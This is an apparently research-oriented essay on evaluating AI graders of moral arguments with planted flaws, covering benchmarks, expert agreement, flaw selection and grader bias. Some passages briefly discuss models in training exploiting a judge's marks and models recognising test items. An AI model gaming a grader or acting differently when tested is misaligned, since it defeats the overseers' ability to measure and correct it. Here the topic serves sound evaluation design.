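One mistaken objection is that line 1 already contains an "ought". Line 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better objection is that the "ought" is hidden in line 2. If all her beliefs are true, including the moral ones, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this objection between 0.95 and 1.

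Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection 0.9, with the explanation that line 1 "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". A grader who gave this explanation in a planted-flaw test would have noticed that the argument was flawed but blamed the wrong line. Cooper and colleagues describe the case as one of the model's largest mistakes, but fairly typical in kind, since the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thinking. Claude Opus 4 is an old model now, and its successors may not make this mistake.

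The ratings also show how far experts can agree about philosophical arguments. Four people separately rated 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. They settled nearly all the large disagreements, to within 0.3 on the scale. The three that remained were about how to read the text, how compelling an intuition was, and whether the author had already allowed for the objection.

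In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong an objection was, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. A planted-flaw test depends on people being able to judge an argument separately from its conclusion. One case is only weak evidence that they usually can, especially since these raters knew one another's work and had hours to talk.

The raters didn't always agree on how much an objection's reliance on a doubtful moral assumption should count against it. For example, one position text argues that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The objection to it assumes that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Choosing a different embryo would have produced a different child, so the deaf child is no worse off. Many people find this assumption attractive at first, but philosophers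 know of serious problems with it.

### How well current models do on LMCA

The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. A perfect model would probably score about 85 rather than 100, because the experts' ratings are somewhat noisy.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine LMCA (60% of the index) with tests of logical consistency and decision theory (20% each). In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 ± 2.1, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Its LMCA score is probably at least 56, which is roughly what it would be if the model had got full marks on the other two tests. The researchers say that the best models are still well below 85 on LMCA, but they loosely expect scores to start levelling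 off near the ceiling in about a year.

The LMCA score is a correlation, so it doesn't change if a model rates every objection 0.2 too high. Two models could therefore have the same score even if one would accept far more bad objections than the other. LMCA mainly measures how well a model ranks objections, so a tester would still have to measure false alarms separately.

A model could also do quite well just by recognising from the style who wrote an objection. In their 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues warn that the objections written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the objections, so a high score largely means agreeing with her. On 209 objections that a colleague also rated, his ratings differed from her first ones by an average of 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from hers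 by 0.208.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up experiment with the same dataset, tested whether a model can learn to judge objections better, and whether it would learn anything beyond style. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, to rate each objection with a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing its reasoning. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The trained judge beat the untrained one in all five splits, and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

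Most of the improvement came from weak objections. The researchers give figures for one of the five test sets, covering objections that the expert had rated at 0.1 or less:

| Who wrote the weak objection | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

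Before training, the judge gave top marks to nearly a third of the bad objections that models had written. Their fluency may have raised their scores. But the dataset's builders had used model judges to choose some of these objections and had deliberately included ones that the judges overrated, so the set contains more objections that model judges overrate than an ordinary collection would.

The researchers scored the trained judge on whether it put objections to the same position in the right order. Lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't have improved that score, so the judge hadn't simply become stricter. But they give no matching figures for strong objections, so it is hard to say whether the judge now undervalues some good ones.

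The researchers had the objections rewritten to check whether the judge had only learned to recognise a style, and the trained judge still did better than the untrained model. But when they translated the objections into Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets, possibly because the training was too short. On one test set, the error on the Mandarin versions was 0.098 for the untrained model, 0.084 after the original training, and 0.055 after four times as much training.

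These results make it unlikely that the judge had just memorised wording. They don't show that it followed the reasoning, because a rewrite keeps other clues, such as whether an objection is vague or makes an obvious point. The researchers acknowledge this. The evidence that the judge follows reasoning would be much more convincing if its ratings also fell when a planted flaw broke the argument's reasoning.

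The researchers hope to use judges like this to train other models, and they expect those models to try to exploit the judge. The experiment with the moral dilemmas suggests that this concern is justified.

### Counterexamples to definitions

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model give a counterexample to a definition and another copy repair the definition, and repeated this many times. Socrates gives this kind of counterexample in Plato's *Republic* when Cephalus proposes that justice means paying one's debts, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon and wants it back after going mad. The study's 20 concepts included several that matter in ethics, such as lying, consenting, forgiving and cheating.

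The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students each judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and Opus 4.5 judged the same 60. The people accepted 32% of them on average, and the model accepted 60%. The model's verdict differed from 108 of the people's 300 verdicts, and in 96 of those cases the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

If we treat each person's verdict as correct, we can calculate the model's score from these numbers. It accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that people accepted and about 47% of those they rejected, so its d′ is about 1.2, which is closer to the score of Ben, the suspicious grader, than to Asha's.

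But the human raters' verdicts are not a reliable answer key. Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters was low, ranging from 0.10 to 0.38, and the model's agreement with the majority verdict was slightly higher, at 0.42. One proposed counterexample to a definition of accusing was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters thought it was a good counterexample, one thought the definition already covered it, and one found the definition ambiguous. In some of the model's apparent false alarms, the person was probably wrong. Still, random noise alone is unlikely to make so many of the disagreements go in the same direction.

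One typical disagreement was about whether children's make-believe is a counterexample to a definition of games that required rules. Four of the five people rejected the counterexample because they didn't think make-believe without rules was a game. The model accepted it and appealed to the authority of developmental psychologists and game theorists.

The model was also judging counterexamples it had written itself. It might judge counterexamples from people or a different model more strictly, but the comparison with human raters didn't include any. Nobody wrote deliberately wrong counterexamples either, which would have made it possible to count false alarms without relying on the raters' opinions.

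In the longest games, which three different models played together, definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but by Opus 4.5's own ratings they stopped getting more accurate after the second round. Many of the later counterexamples were invalid, so the models were often fixing problems that didn't exist. A tester who prepares a clean moral argument by asking models to keep finding and fixing faults may therefore end up with a longer argument that is no sounder.

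### What rubric scores measure

Rubrics are the usual way to score moral reasoning, but the scores depend heavily on the rubric's wording. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the *MoReBench* rubrics, scores rose by about 18 points. On the rewritten rubrics, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. That may be true, but a very small model gets 89% on the test, so it may have become too easy. They observe that human criteria often included more than one requirement, such as mentioning a consideration and explaining how it affects the overall reasoning. Some of these extra requirements were probably unfair. But explaining how a consideration affects the conclusion is a large part of arguing for a verdict, and a rubric without this requirement will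 give a list of relevant points almost as high a score as an argument.

Other scoring methods have a similar problem with wording. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, an automated judge compared the claims that models found in an argument with a reference list. If the list had one claim that deception and promise-breaking are wrong, the judge could give zero to a model that split it into two. The same could happen in a planted-flaw test if a program compares a grader's comments with the record of the flaw, so people should check a sample of the apparent misses.

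In another experiment, Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the rubrics themselves. Rubrics from three leading models contained 84% to 89% of what was in the human experts' rubrics. Rubrics from four much smaller models contained 81% to 86%, even though those models' own answers to the dilemmas scored only 53% to 58% against the experts' rubrics. So even small models can list most of the considerations that an expert thinks relevant. They don't mention all of them when they answer a question, but a good answer may not need to.

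A rubric score therefore mainly measures how many of the expected points an answer covers. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that testing for logical fallacies, and for whether the recommendation fits the argument, is "beyond the current rubric's method setup". They also note that they had no human answers to the dilemmas for comparison, so we don't know whether a philosopher would score 60 or 90 on the same rubrics.

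## Which flaws should be planted?

The first tester to plant flaws in moral arguments will have no earlier set to copy. Choosing which flaws to plant is a sampling problem. If a tester plants 30 flaws, the results are a good guide to how a grader will handle the thousands it will be given later only if the planted flaws resemble those.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of equivocations and 30% of false empirical premises. On a test with four equivocations for every false premise, it catches 78% of the flaws. If the essays it later marks have the opposite mix, it will catch only 42%. A tester who knew the real mix could correct for this by weighting each flaw type by its frequency in ordinary essays. Since nobody knows the mix for moral essays, the tester should at least publish a separate detection rate for each type, so that others can reweight the results when better information appears.

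### Planted bugs in software

Programmers have faced this problem for decades. They check a program with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. To check the tests themselves, they can use mutation testing, which makes many copies of the program, each with one small planted bug, and counts how many the tests catch. For example, a program might give a discount to customers aged 65 or over, and the planted bug might change this to "over 65". Tests that use only customers aged 40 and 80 will miss the bug, but a test with a customer aged exactly 65 will catch it.

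Real bugs are often larger than planted ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, gave two reasons why small planted bugs might still be a fair substitute. They assumed that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so most real bugs are small. They also proposed a "coupling effect", meaning that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple errors will catch most complex ones.

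In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just and colleagues (2014) tested whether planted bugs can stand in for real ones, using 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. Test sets that caught more planted bugs also tended to catch more real ones, even after accounting for how much of each program the tests ran. For 73% of the real bugs, tests that exposed the bug also caught more of the planted ones. Another 10% would have needed better rules for planting bugs, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among the planted bugs. Some of those came from using the wrong algorithm, which no small edit can imitate.

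Both of the 1978 assumptions are less likely to hold for moral arguments. A student essay may be confused throughout, rather than a sound argument with one step changed. A grader who notices when "responsible" changes its meaning may not notice that an essay on organ donation never considers the donor's family. The most useful thing to borrow from software testing is the check by Just and colleagues. A tester could give the same dozen graders a set of arguments with planted flaws and a set of real essays whose faults experts have agreed on, and see whether the graders who do well on one set also do well on the other.

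### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted bugs can also help to estimate how many real ones are left. The logic is the same as when ecologists tag some fish, release them and see what share of the next catch has tags. If a reader finds half of the planted flaws, perhaps the same reader has found half of the natural ones, meaning the flaws that were there already:

total natural flaws = planted × natural found / planted found

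Suppose a tester plants 20 flaws in a collection of moral essays. A grader finds 10 of them, along with 6 natural flaws. The estimated total is 20 × 6 / 10 = 12 natural flaws, so about 6 remain undiscovered.

The formula works only if planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. If the grader catches 50% of planted flaws but only 25% of natural ones, the 6 natural flaws it found imply a total of about 24, while the formula gives 12. In general, the estimate is off by a factor equal to the ratio of the two detection rates. It is too high if the planted flaws are harder to find than the natural ones.

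The estimate has two smaller problems. The grader's detection rate is based on only 20 planted flaws, of which it found 10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. That uncertainty alone puts the number of natural flaws anywhere from 9 to 20. Experts also need to check the six natural flaws the grader reported, because the tester has no record of them. If they decide that two of the six objections were mistaken, the estimate drops from 12 to 8. In ethics, experts may well disagree about which objections are mistaken.

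### Tests built on real errors

The gap between planted and natural flaws is hard to measure, but some researchers have tested models on natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a test that uses real mistakes in scientific papers. The researchers started with withdrawn papers and with PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. An automatic filter left about 27,000 complaints that pointed to a specific place in a paper. Dropping older papers and complaints that depended on outside evidence left 273. The researchers then kept an error only if the paper's authors had admitted it and a reader could find it from the paper alone, which left 91 errors in 83 papers.

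Ten models read the papers and listed every error they could find. The best, OpenAI's o3, caught 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched one. The scoring treated the rest as false alarms. Some may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, though Son and colleagues think this was rare.

The errors in SPOT are real, but they aren't a random sample. Somebody had to notice each one, complain about it and get the authors to agree. Errors that no reader has spotted can't get into such a collection, and those are presumably the hardest to find. Duplicated images also dominated the collection at first, so the researchers cut them back to 27 of the 91 errors.

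That decision affected which model scored highest. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, found under 5% of the equation errors but 44.4% of the duplicated images. In a set containing only these two types, GPT-4.1 would overtake o3 once duplicated images made up roughly 60% of the errors. A tester who uses real errors must therefore still decide how many of each type to include.

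Scores on SPOT's errors have risen a lot since then, though it is hard to say how much. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.2% of them in a single reading. Google's tool, which splits a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, caught 89.7%. In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about operators in its single reading, while the tool built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

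Jayaram and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the original ones, partly because they accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the earlier scoring was stricter. The choice of errors also matters, since equations were already o3's best category. The newer model may have seen the retraction notices during training. The comparison counted only the errors caught, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

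SPOT's 21.1% can't be fairly compared with the 39.1% that GPT 5 scored on planted errors in FLAWS, because the two tests used different models, papers and scoring rules, and FLAWS had discarded the errors its own writers could find. A fair test of whether planted errors are easier to find would need planted and real errors in the same texts, with the same graders and the same rule for what counts as finding an error.

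In trials before two computer science conferences, Google's tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Among authors who answered a survey, 11.6% at one conference and 35.4% at the other said it had found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. These figures don't show how many errors the tool missed. If the researchers had also planted errors in copies of the papers, they could have used the formula above to estimate that number roughly.

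### Choosing between proposals with no planted flaw

Scores can fall much further when nobody has planted a definite mistake. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to 45 questions, and nobody altered them. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both.

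Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%.

Fable 5 and Opus 5 seem to do far better on planted flaws than on TASTE. When Ebadian and colleagues showed them pairs of machine-learning proposals, one with a planted flaw, the models chose the sound one 86–88% of the time. But the proposals in a planted pair are nearly identical except that one has a particular fault. Two proposals in TASTE can differ in topic, ambition and practicality, and the right answer is the one a particular researcher preferred. Other researchers share that preference only about three-quarters of the time. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, agreement was 53%, barely above chance.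 A model could therefore do badly on TASTE because it misses serious faults or because its judgments of which research is worth doing differ from the researcher's.

The researchers and the models were both told not to reward a proposal for how closely it answered the question behind it, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. A grader of moral essays could make a similar mistake, so a test should include some essays that answer the question directly with a flawed argument and some that approach it indirectly with a sound one.

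### The type of flaw can reverse a ranking

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents LoFa, a test that shows how much can depend on the type of fallacy. LoFa measures whether fallacious arguments change a model's answers to questions with known factual answers, not whether the model detects the fallacy. One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen, and a fallacious argument is that it must be silicon because sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

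Each trial starts by checking that the model knows the answer and sticks to it when someone merely asserts the wrong one. The model then reads up to three arguments that use one type of fallacy, and answers the question again after each. The table shows how often the models avoided the wrong answer through all three rounds, for three of the ten fallacies and one of the four sets of questions.

| Model | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
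|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 67% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19% | 81% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 39% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 74% | 97% |

Equivocation swayed the three Llama models far more than circular reasoning did. For the other three models, the gap between these two flaws was 4 to 12 points. GPT-4 resisted equivocation much better than the largest Llama did, but appeals to authority much worse, so a tester who planted only one of these two flaws would rank the models differently depending on which one they chose.

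All six models are old, and current ones may have different weaknesses or fewer of them. The models that wrote the arguments could also use invented facts, so a Llama model that seemed persuaded by an "equivocation" may have believed a false fact instead. That wouldn't easily explain the gaps between fallacy types, because the writers had invented facts for every type, but they may have used them more for some types than for others.

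A model that knows the answer can also resist an argument more easily, because it can ignore a clever case for silicon without finding the mistake in it. A grader of a moral essay has no agreed answer to rely on, and if the essay doesn't persuade it, that may only be because it already held the opposite view. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to predict how often graders will detect flaws in moral arguments. They are a good reason to plant several types of flaw and report each one separately, starting with the types that are neutral between ethical views.

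### Severity and difficulty

Son and colleagues used what happened to each paper as a simple measure of how serious its error was. The papers' authors published corrections for 59 of the 91 errors and retracted the papers for the other 32. A similar test for moral arguments is to ask what an honest author would do on learning of the flaw. If the organ-donation argument gave a wrong number of deaths, its author could correct the number and keep the conclusion. An author who learned that opt-out laws had not sharply increased donation in every country would have to withdraw the argument or find a new one.

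Most of the planted flaws should make a difference to the argument, since a grader can reasonably ignore a slip that doesn't. A few minor flaws are still worth including to test whether the grader deducts more marks for serious flaws, as it should, or the same number for every mistake.

How hard a flaw is to find is separate from how serious it is, although the two are easy to confuse. A serious flaw can be simple to explain and still be hard to see. For example, one author in Google's trials described the fatal mistake in a paper as "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

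Making a false figure subtler often makes the flaw milder as well. "Half of all living kidney donors die within a month" is absurd. "One in 500 dies" is still several times too high, and few graders would notice, but it is also a much weaker reason for hospitals to stop accepting donors. A grader who passes over it may have missed the error or judged that it hardly matters. An equivocation is easier to make subtler without making it milder. In Dana's case, the tester can put the two uses of "responsible" in neighbouring sentences, or three paragraphs apart with a discussion of road safety between them. The logical mistake is equally serious in both versions, so a difference in detection must come from how visible it is.

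Planted flaws are more informative if they vary in difficulty. Most should be ones that some graders in a trial run caught and others missed, because a flaw that every grader catches, or every grader misses, can't help to tell them apart. But a few blatant flaws are worth keeping. A model that misses the subtle equivocations but catches the blatant ones is following the argument to some extent, while a model that misses both may not be checking the reasoning at all, or may have misunderstood its instructions.

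### Flaws on both sides

The earlier flawed argument for opt-out donation treated people who had not objected as if they had decided to donate. A tester who planted flaws only in arguments for opt-out laws would give an advantage to graders who dislike those laws, because they would be looking for faults. Each moral question therefore needs flawed and clean arguments on both sides, and ideally the same type of flaw. Here is a match for the earlier equivocation, in an argument against opt-out:

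> Most people never sign up as donors, so most people have not consented to donation. Taking organs from people who have not consented goes against their wishes. Under an opt-out law, doctors would therefore act against the wishes of most of the people whose organs they took.

If "consented" means "signed up", the second sentence is false, because many people who never signed up would be glad to donate. If it means "been willing", the first sentence is false for the same reason. The mistake is factual under either meaning, as it is in the argument on the other side, and an opponent of opt-out laws can admit it without giving up their position.

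With arguments on both sides, the tester can also find out what kind of bias a grader has. Imagine a grader who favours opt-out laws and gets these results:

| | Arguments for opt-out | Arguments against opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 50% | 90% |
| Clean arguments wrongly flagged | 5% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | 0.82 | −0.51 |

The grader tells flawed arguments from clean ones about equally well on both sides, but it needs less evidence to fault an argument it disagrees with. This makes it seem more skilful at reading opposing arguments in the top row. A single detection rate of 70% would have hidden this lower threshold, and so would a test without clean arguments.

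### Who writes the flaws

The habits of whoever writes the flaws can affect the test's results. Hassell and colleagues' detection rates, for instance, changed when a different model planted the errors. A single writer also decides the mix of flaw types, perhaps without meaning to. Claude models planned the flaws for Ebadian and colleagues, and only 2.8% were data leaks, in which a system gets information it shouldn't have. Real proposals could contain leaks far more or less often.

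It is safer to use several writers, both people and models, and to compare the detection rates for each. If a grader catches 80% of the flaws written by one model and 45% of those written by philosophy tutors, an average would hide that difference, which is the most useful result. A model being tested as a grader should not be the only writer of the flaws, since it may overlook the same kinds of mistake when reading as when writing.

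Tutors could also supply realistic flaws from years of student essays they have annotated. A tester could collect the mistakes that several tutors independently marked and plant each one in a clean argument on another topic. The flaws would come from real authors, and the tester would still know exactly where each one is. The collection would share SPOT's weakness, since it would contain only mistakes that a tutor had noticed.

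### Keeping only what models miss

Testers who want a hard test often throw out the flaws that current models catch. This avoids spending effort on items that no longer distinguish good graders from better ones, but it distorts the results in two ways.

Keeping only the flaws that one model missed is unfair to that model. Suppose two models each catch 80% of the flaws and their misses are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the flaws that the first model missed, the first will score close to zero and the second will still score 80%, although they are equally good. In practice their misses overlap, so the second model's score would also fall, but usually by less.

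Filtering for flaws that models miss also raises the share of bad items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 planted flaws are not really flaws, and a competent model catches 80% of the other 950 and rightly flags none of the 50. It is then counted as missing 240 items, of which 190 are real flaws and 50 are mistakes in the answer key. Bad items rise from 5% of the original set to 21% of the filtered one. The audit of the machine-learning proposals found the same concentration of bad items among the pairs that the top models had missed. A tester who filters should have the experts recheck the items afterwards and should also publish scores on an unfiltered sample.

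### Keeping the items secret

A planted flaw is useful only until graders have been trained on it. Language models train on public text, so a published set of flawed arguments and its answer key may end up in the next model's training data. Test builders have tried to avoid this by using recent material, as Xi and colleagues did with papers posted after January 2025, but that protection fades as newer models arrive. Baig and colleagues instead release their pairs only on request, to AI safety researchers.

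If the test items are secret, outsiders can't check whether the planted flaws are real, which is the first thing a sceptic will want to know about flaws in moral arguments. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and perhaps a fifth of the items, chosen at random, and let independent experts examine the rest in private. If a later model does much better on the published items than on the secret ones, the published items were probably in its training data. New arguments are also safer than famous ones like Mill's, because a model's training data may include criticisms of the famous ones.

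### Realistic flaws or the worst ones

Realistic flaws are the right choice when writers are trying to argue well. A tutor who wants help with marking needs to know how many ordinary mistakes a model will miss, and a test full of ingenious traps would make the model look worse than it would be in the tutor's class. Realistic flaws also let the tester report a miss rate, because there is a population of essays to which the rate applies.

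Planting worst-case flaws makes sense when whoever writes the arguments has a reason to get bad ones past the grader. This is true of a language model in training, which is rewarded for whatever the grader approves, even if nobody intended it to cheat. In the training experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the model had eight tries at each dilemma. If a certain kind of flawed argument gets past a grader 20% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight gets through is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The true chance is probably lower because one model's attempts will resemble each other, but training repeats the process thousands of times and reinforces whatever gets through. An 80% detection rate could therefore be useless in training, even though it would be good enough for a tutor.

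There is no natural population of worst-case flaws to sample from, so the percentage a grader catches means little without knowing how hard the writers tried to fool it. It is more informative to give skilled writers, or a model, a fixed number of attempts to get a flawed argument past the grader, show them its marks after each attempt, and report how many attempts they needed. Because the easiest way to get past a good grader is to write a good argument, experts would still have to confirm that each successful argument is flawed.

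Most testers should build the realistic set first, because without it they can't tell whether a grader is fit for ordinary use. Anyone who plans to train a model on the grader's marks also needs the worst-case set, and should report the two scores separately because an average wouldn't show how well the grader does on either set.

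## What does a detection rate show about a grader, and what does it leave out?

People care about a detection rate mainly as a sign of something broader, that the grader is good at grading moral arguments. Getting from one to the other takes several claims:

1. The grader catches the planted flaws in a test.
2. It catches similar flaws in ordinary essays, when nobody has announced a test.
3. It takes off a sensible number of marks for them.
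4. It judges the rest of the essay well, including what the author left out.

The test measures only the first of these, and a grader could pass it and still fail on any of the others. A bad result is more conclusive, because a grader who doesn't notice a broken step can't take it into account when choosing a mark.

### Why a miss is stronger evidence than a catch

Suppose half the graders in a pool are competent and half are careless. The competent ones catch 95% of blatant flaws in steps the conclusion depends on, and the careless ones catch 60%. Missing one such flaw lowers the chance that a randomly picked grader is competent from 50% to 11%, while catching it raises that chance only to 61%.

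If the catches are independent, a grader who catches five blatant flaws in a row is about 91% likely to be competent. But this is only evidence against carelessness. Some graders might catch 95% of the flaws, as competent graders do, and still have no sense of proportion, failing a good essay for one bad sentence. No number of catches could distinguish them from competent graders.

A grader can miss a single flaw because, for example, the rubric has no criterion for it or a charitable reading repairs the step, but repeated misses of obvious flaws are much harder to explain this way. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A third of the errors were blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. One reviewer they tested, OpenReviewer-8B, is a small model trained on about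 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences. It caught fewer than 3% of the errors in either field, so it must have missed more than 90% of the blatant ones. A model trained to imitate tutors' comments on ethics essays could fail in the same way, although OpenReviewer's small size may have contributed as much to its failure as its training did.

Some direct evidence suggests that people who catch planted flaws are also better reviewers in general. Callaham and colleagues (1998), in the medical journal *JAMA*, compared editors' ratings of 124 reviewers with the number of flaws each reported in an invented paper. The correlation was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. How often reviewers' recommendations matched editors' decisions was a poor predictor of how many flaws they found, which is another reason not to judge graders by whether they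 agree with the final verdict.

A correlation of 0.53 means that the flaw counts account for about 28% of the variation in the ratings. The true link is probably stronger, because both measures are noisy. But editors may simply like reviews that list many faults, whether or not the faults are real. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* points out that a standard scale for rating reviews measures how thorough they are, but not whether the criticisms are valid or whether the reviewer recognised the paper's flaws.

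### Weighing flaws and noticing gaps

Two graders can have the same detection rate and still grade very differently. Both might catch 90% of planted equivocations, for example, while one takes off five marks each time and the other takes off fifty.

Model reviewers may well give minor points too much attention. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) examined where models found the weaknesses they reported in papers from four recent conferences. In almost every case, about half or more of the weaknesses drew at least partly on the appendix, which authors often treat as secondary. Only 17% of the weaknesses GPT reported and 10% of those Claude reported came from the appendix alone, and an appendix can contain a fatal mistake. But a grader of moral essays could similarly comment at length on a doubtful footnote and say little about the main argument.

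Good graders also notice what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text, and gave the papers to various models and two commercial review tools. Seven errors got past every system, and all seven were omissions. In one, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader has reason to ask whether they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

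In a moral essay, an omission can be the worst fault. An argument for opt-out organ donation might be accurate and valid at every step but never mention the dead person's family. A tester can plant this flaw by deleting a paragraph, but experts would then have to agree that the argument needed it, and someone who thinks that only the donor's wishes count would not. Ethics has no equivalent of the reporting standards that settle many such questions in psychology. Tests of moral graders will therefore tend to contain few omissions, and their detection rates will show little about how well a grader notices them.

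### Objections to the test

**A detection rate rewards graders for making many objections.** A grader that makes dozens of small complaints is more likely to hit the planted flaw. Including clean arguments in the test exposes graders that object to sound reasoning, but it gives less protection against this problem. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments, about 70 per paper, and caught 66 errors. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and caught 52. About 9% of GPT-5.5's comments matched a planted error, compared with 23% of Opus 4.8's. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the papers presumably had faults of their own and Litvak didn't check for false alarms. Still, a student who gets 70 criticisms of one essay won't know which ones matter. Testers can avoid rewarding long lists of complaints by allowing each grader only two or three objections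 per argument.

When the planted flaw is a false premise, the detection rate measures the grader's knowledge of facts. Zubeldia and colleagues' results show how much that knowledge might matter. Some of their planted errors misreported what a cited paper had found. On the astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited work caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. On the machine-learning papers, it caught 53%, while the best of the others caught 58% to 60%. The researchers think the models already knew the machine-learning literature better. Another possible reason is that a different model planted the errors in each field.

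Graders should know the relevant facts. A tutor who believes that half of all kidney donors die within a month shouldn't be marking essays about kidney donation. But not knowing a fact is different from being unable to follow an argument, and a tester can tell the two apart by giving some graders a page of relevant facts. If those graders still pass the false premise, the problem is how they read.

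A test probably overstates what a grader will catch in ordinary marking if the grader knows to look for flaws. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which language models were poor at finding flaws when asked to review a whole paper, but did better when asked specifically for errors. This seems less of a concern with people, since knowing about the study made little difference in the first *BMJ* trial.

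The best remedy is to slip an occasional flawed essay into a grader's normal work. To avoid offending human graders, get their agreement in advance, but don't tell them when it will happen. A model doesn't need to agree, but the planted essays have to look like the others, or the model may recognise them as a test.

**The grader may see the flaw and rightly think it minor.** An author who gives three reasons for opt-out laws, one of which equivocates on "consent", still has two good reasons. A small deduction would be correct, but a test based only on marks might record it as a miss. The grader's comments will show that it saw the flaw. To find out whether the deduction was reasonable, the tester can ask several experts beforehand how many marks they would deduct for the flaw. They will give a range, perhaps five to fifteen marks out of 100. A deduction of forty would then be too harsh, but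 the grader's detection rate would not show that.

**The hardest objection to answer is that graders trained on planted flaws may learn to recognise only planted flaws.** Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The training did not significantly improve the models' performance, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the artificial ones, even though the artificial errors gave good coverage of the kinds the models made. Sometimes a model noticed its own mistake and then repeated it.

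The result may not carry over to grading, because correcting one's own reasoning is different from grading someone else's essay. But it is a reason to discount a high detection rate if the grader has practised on similar items. Even secret items by new writers can't show that the grader finds mistakes that nobody planted. Testing that requires real essays with faults that experts have identified.

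### If models catch more than people

In science, models now probably catch more planted errors than people do. Medical reviewers found a quarter to a third of the major errors planted in a paper, while the best system in Litvak's test caught 71% of the errors planted there. The papers and errors were different, so these figures can't be compared directly. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that an invented paper's results didn't support its conclusions. In medical reviewing, this is the closest equivalent to missing that a moral argument's justification doesn't support its verdict.

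Human marks would then be a bad standard for whether a step in an argument is broken. Suppose ten tutors don't notice that Dana's argument uses "responsible" in two senses, and they give it an average of 75. A model gives it 50 and explains the equivocation correctly. A researcher who scores graders by their agreement with people would rank this model below one that missed the flaw and gave the argument 75. A model trained to agree with the tutors would learn to make the same mistake.

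A higher detection rate would not mean that the model's marks are better overall, because the tutors may be better at everything else that goes into a mark.

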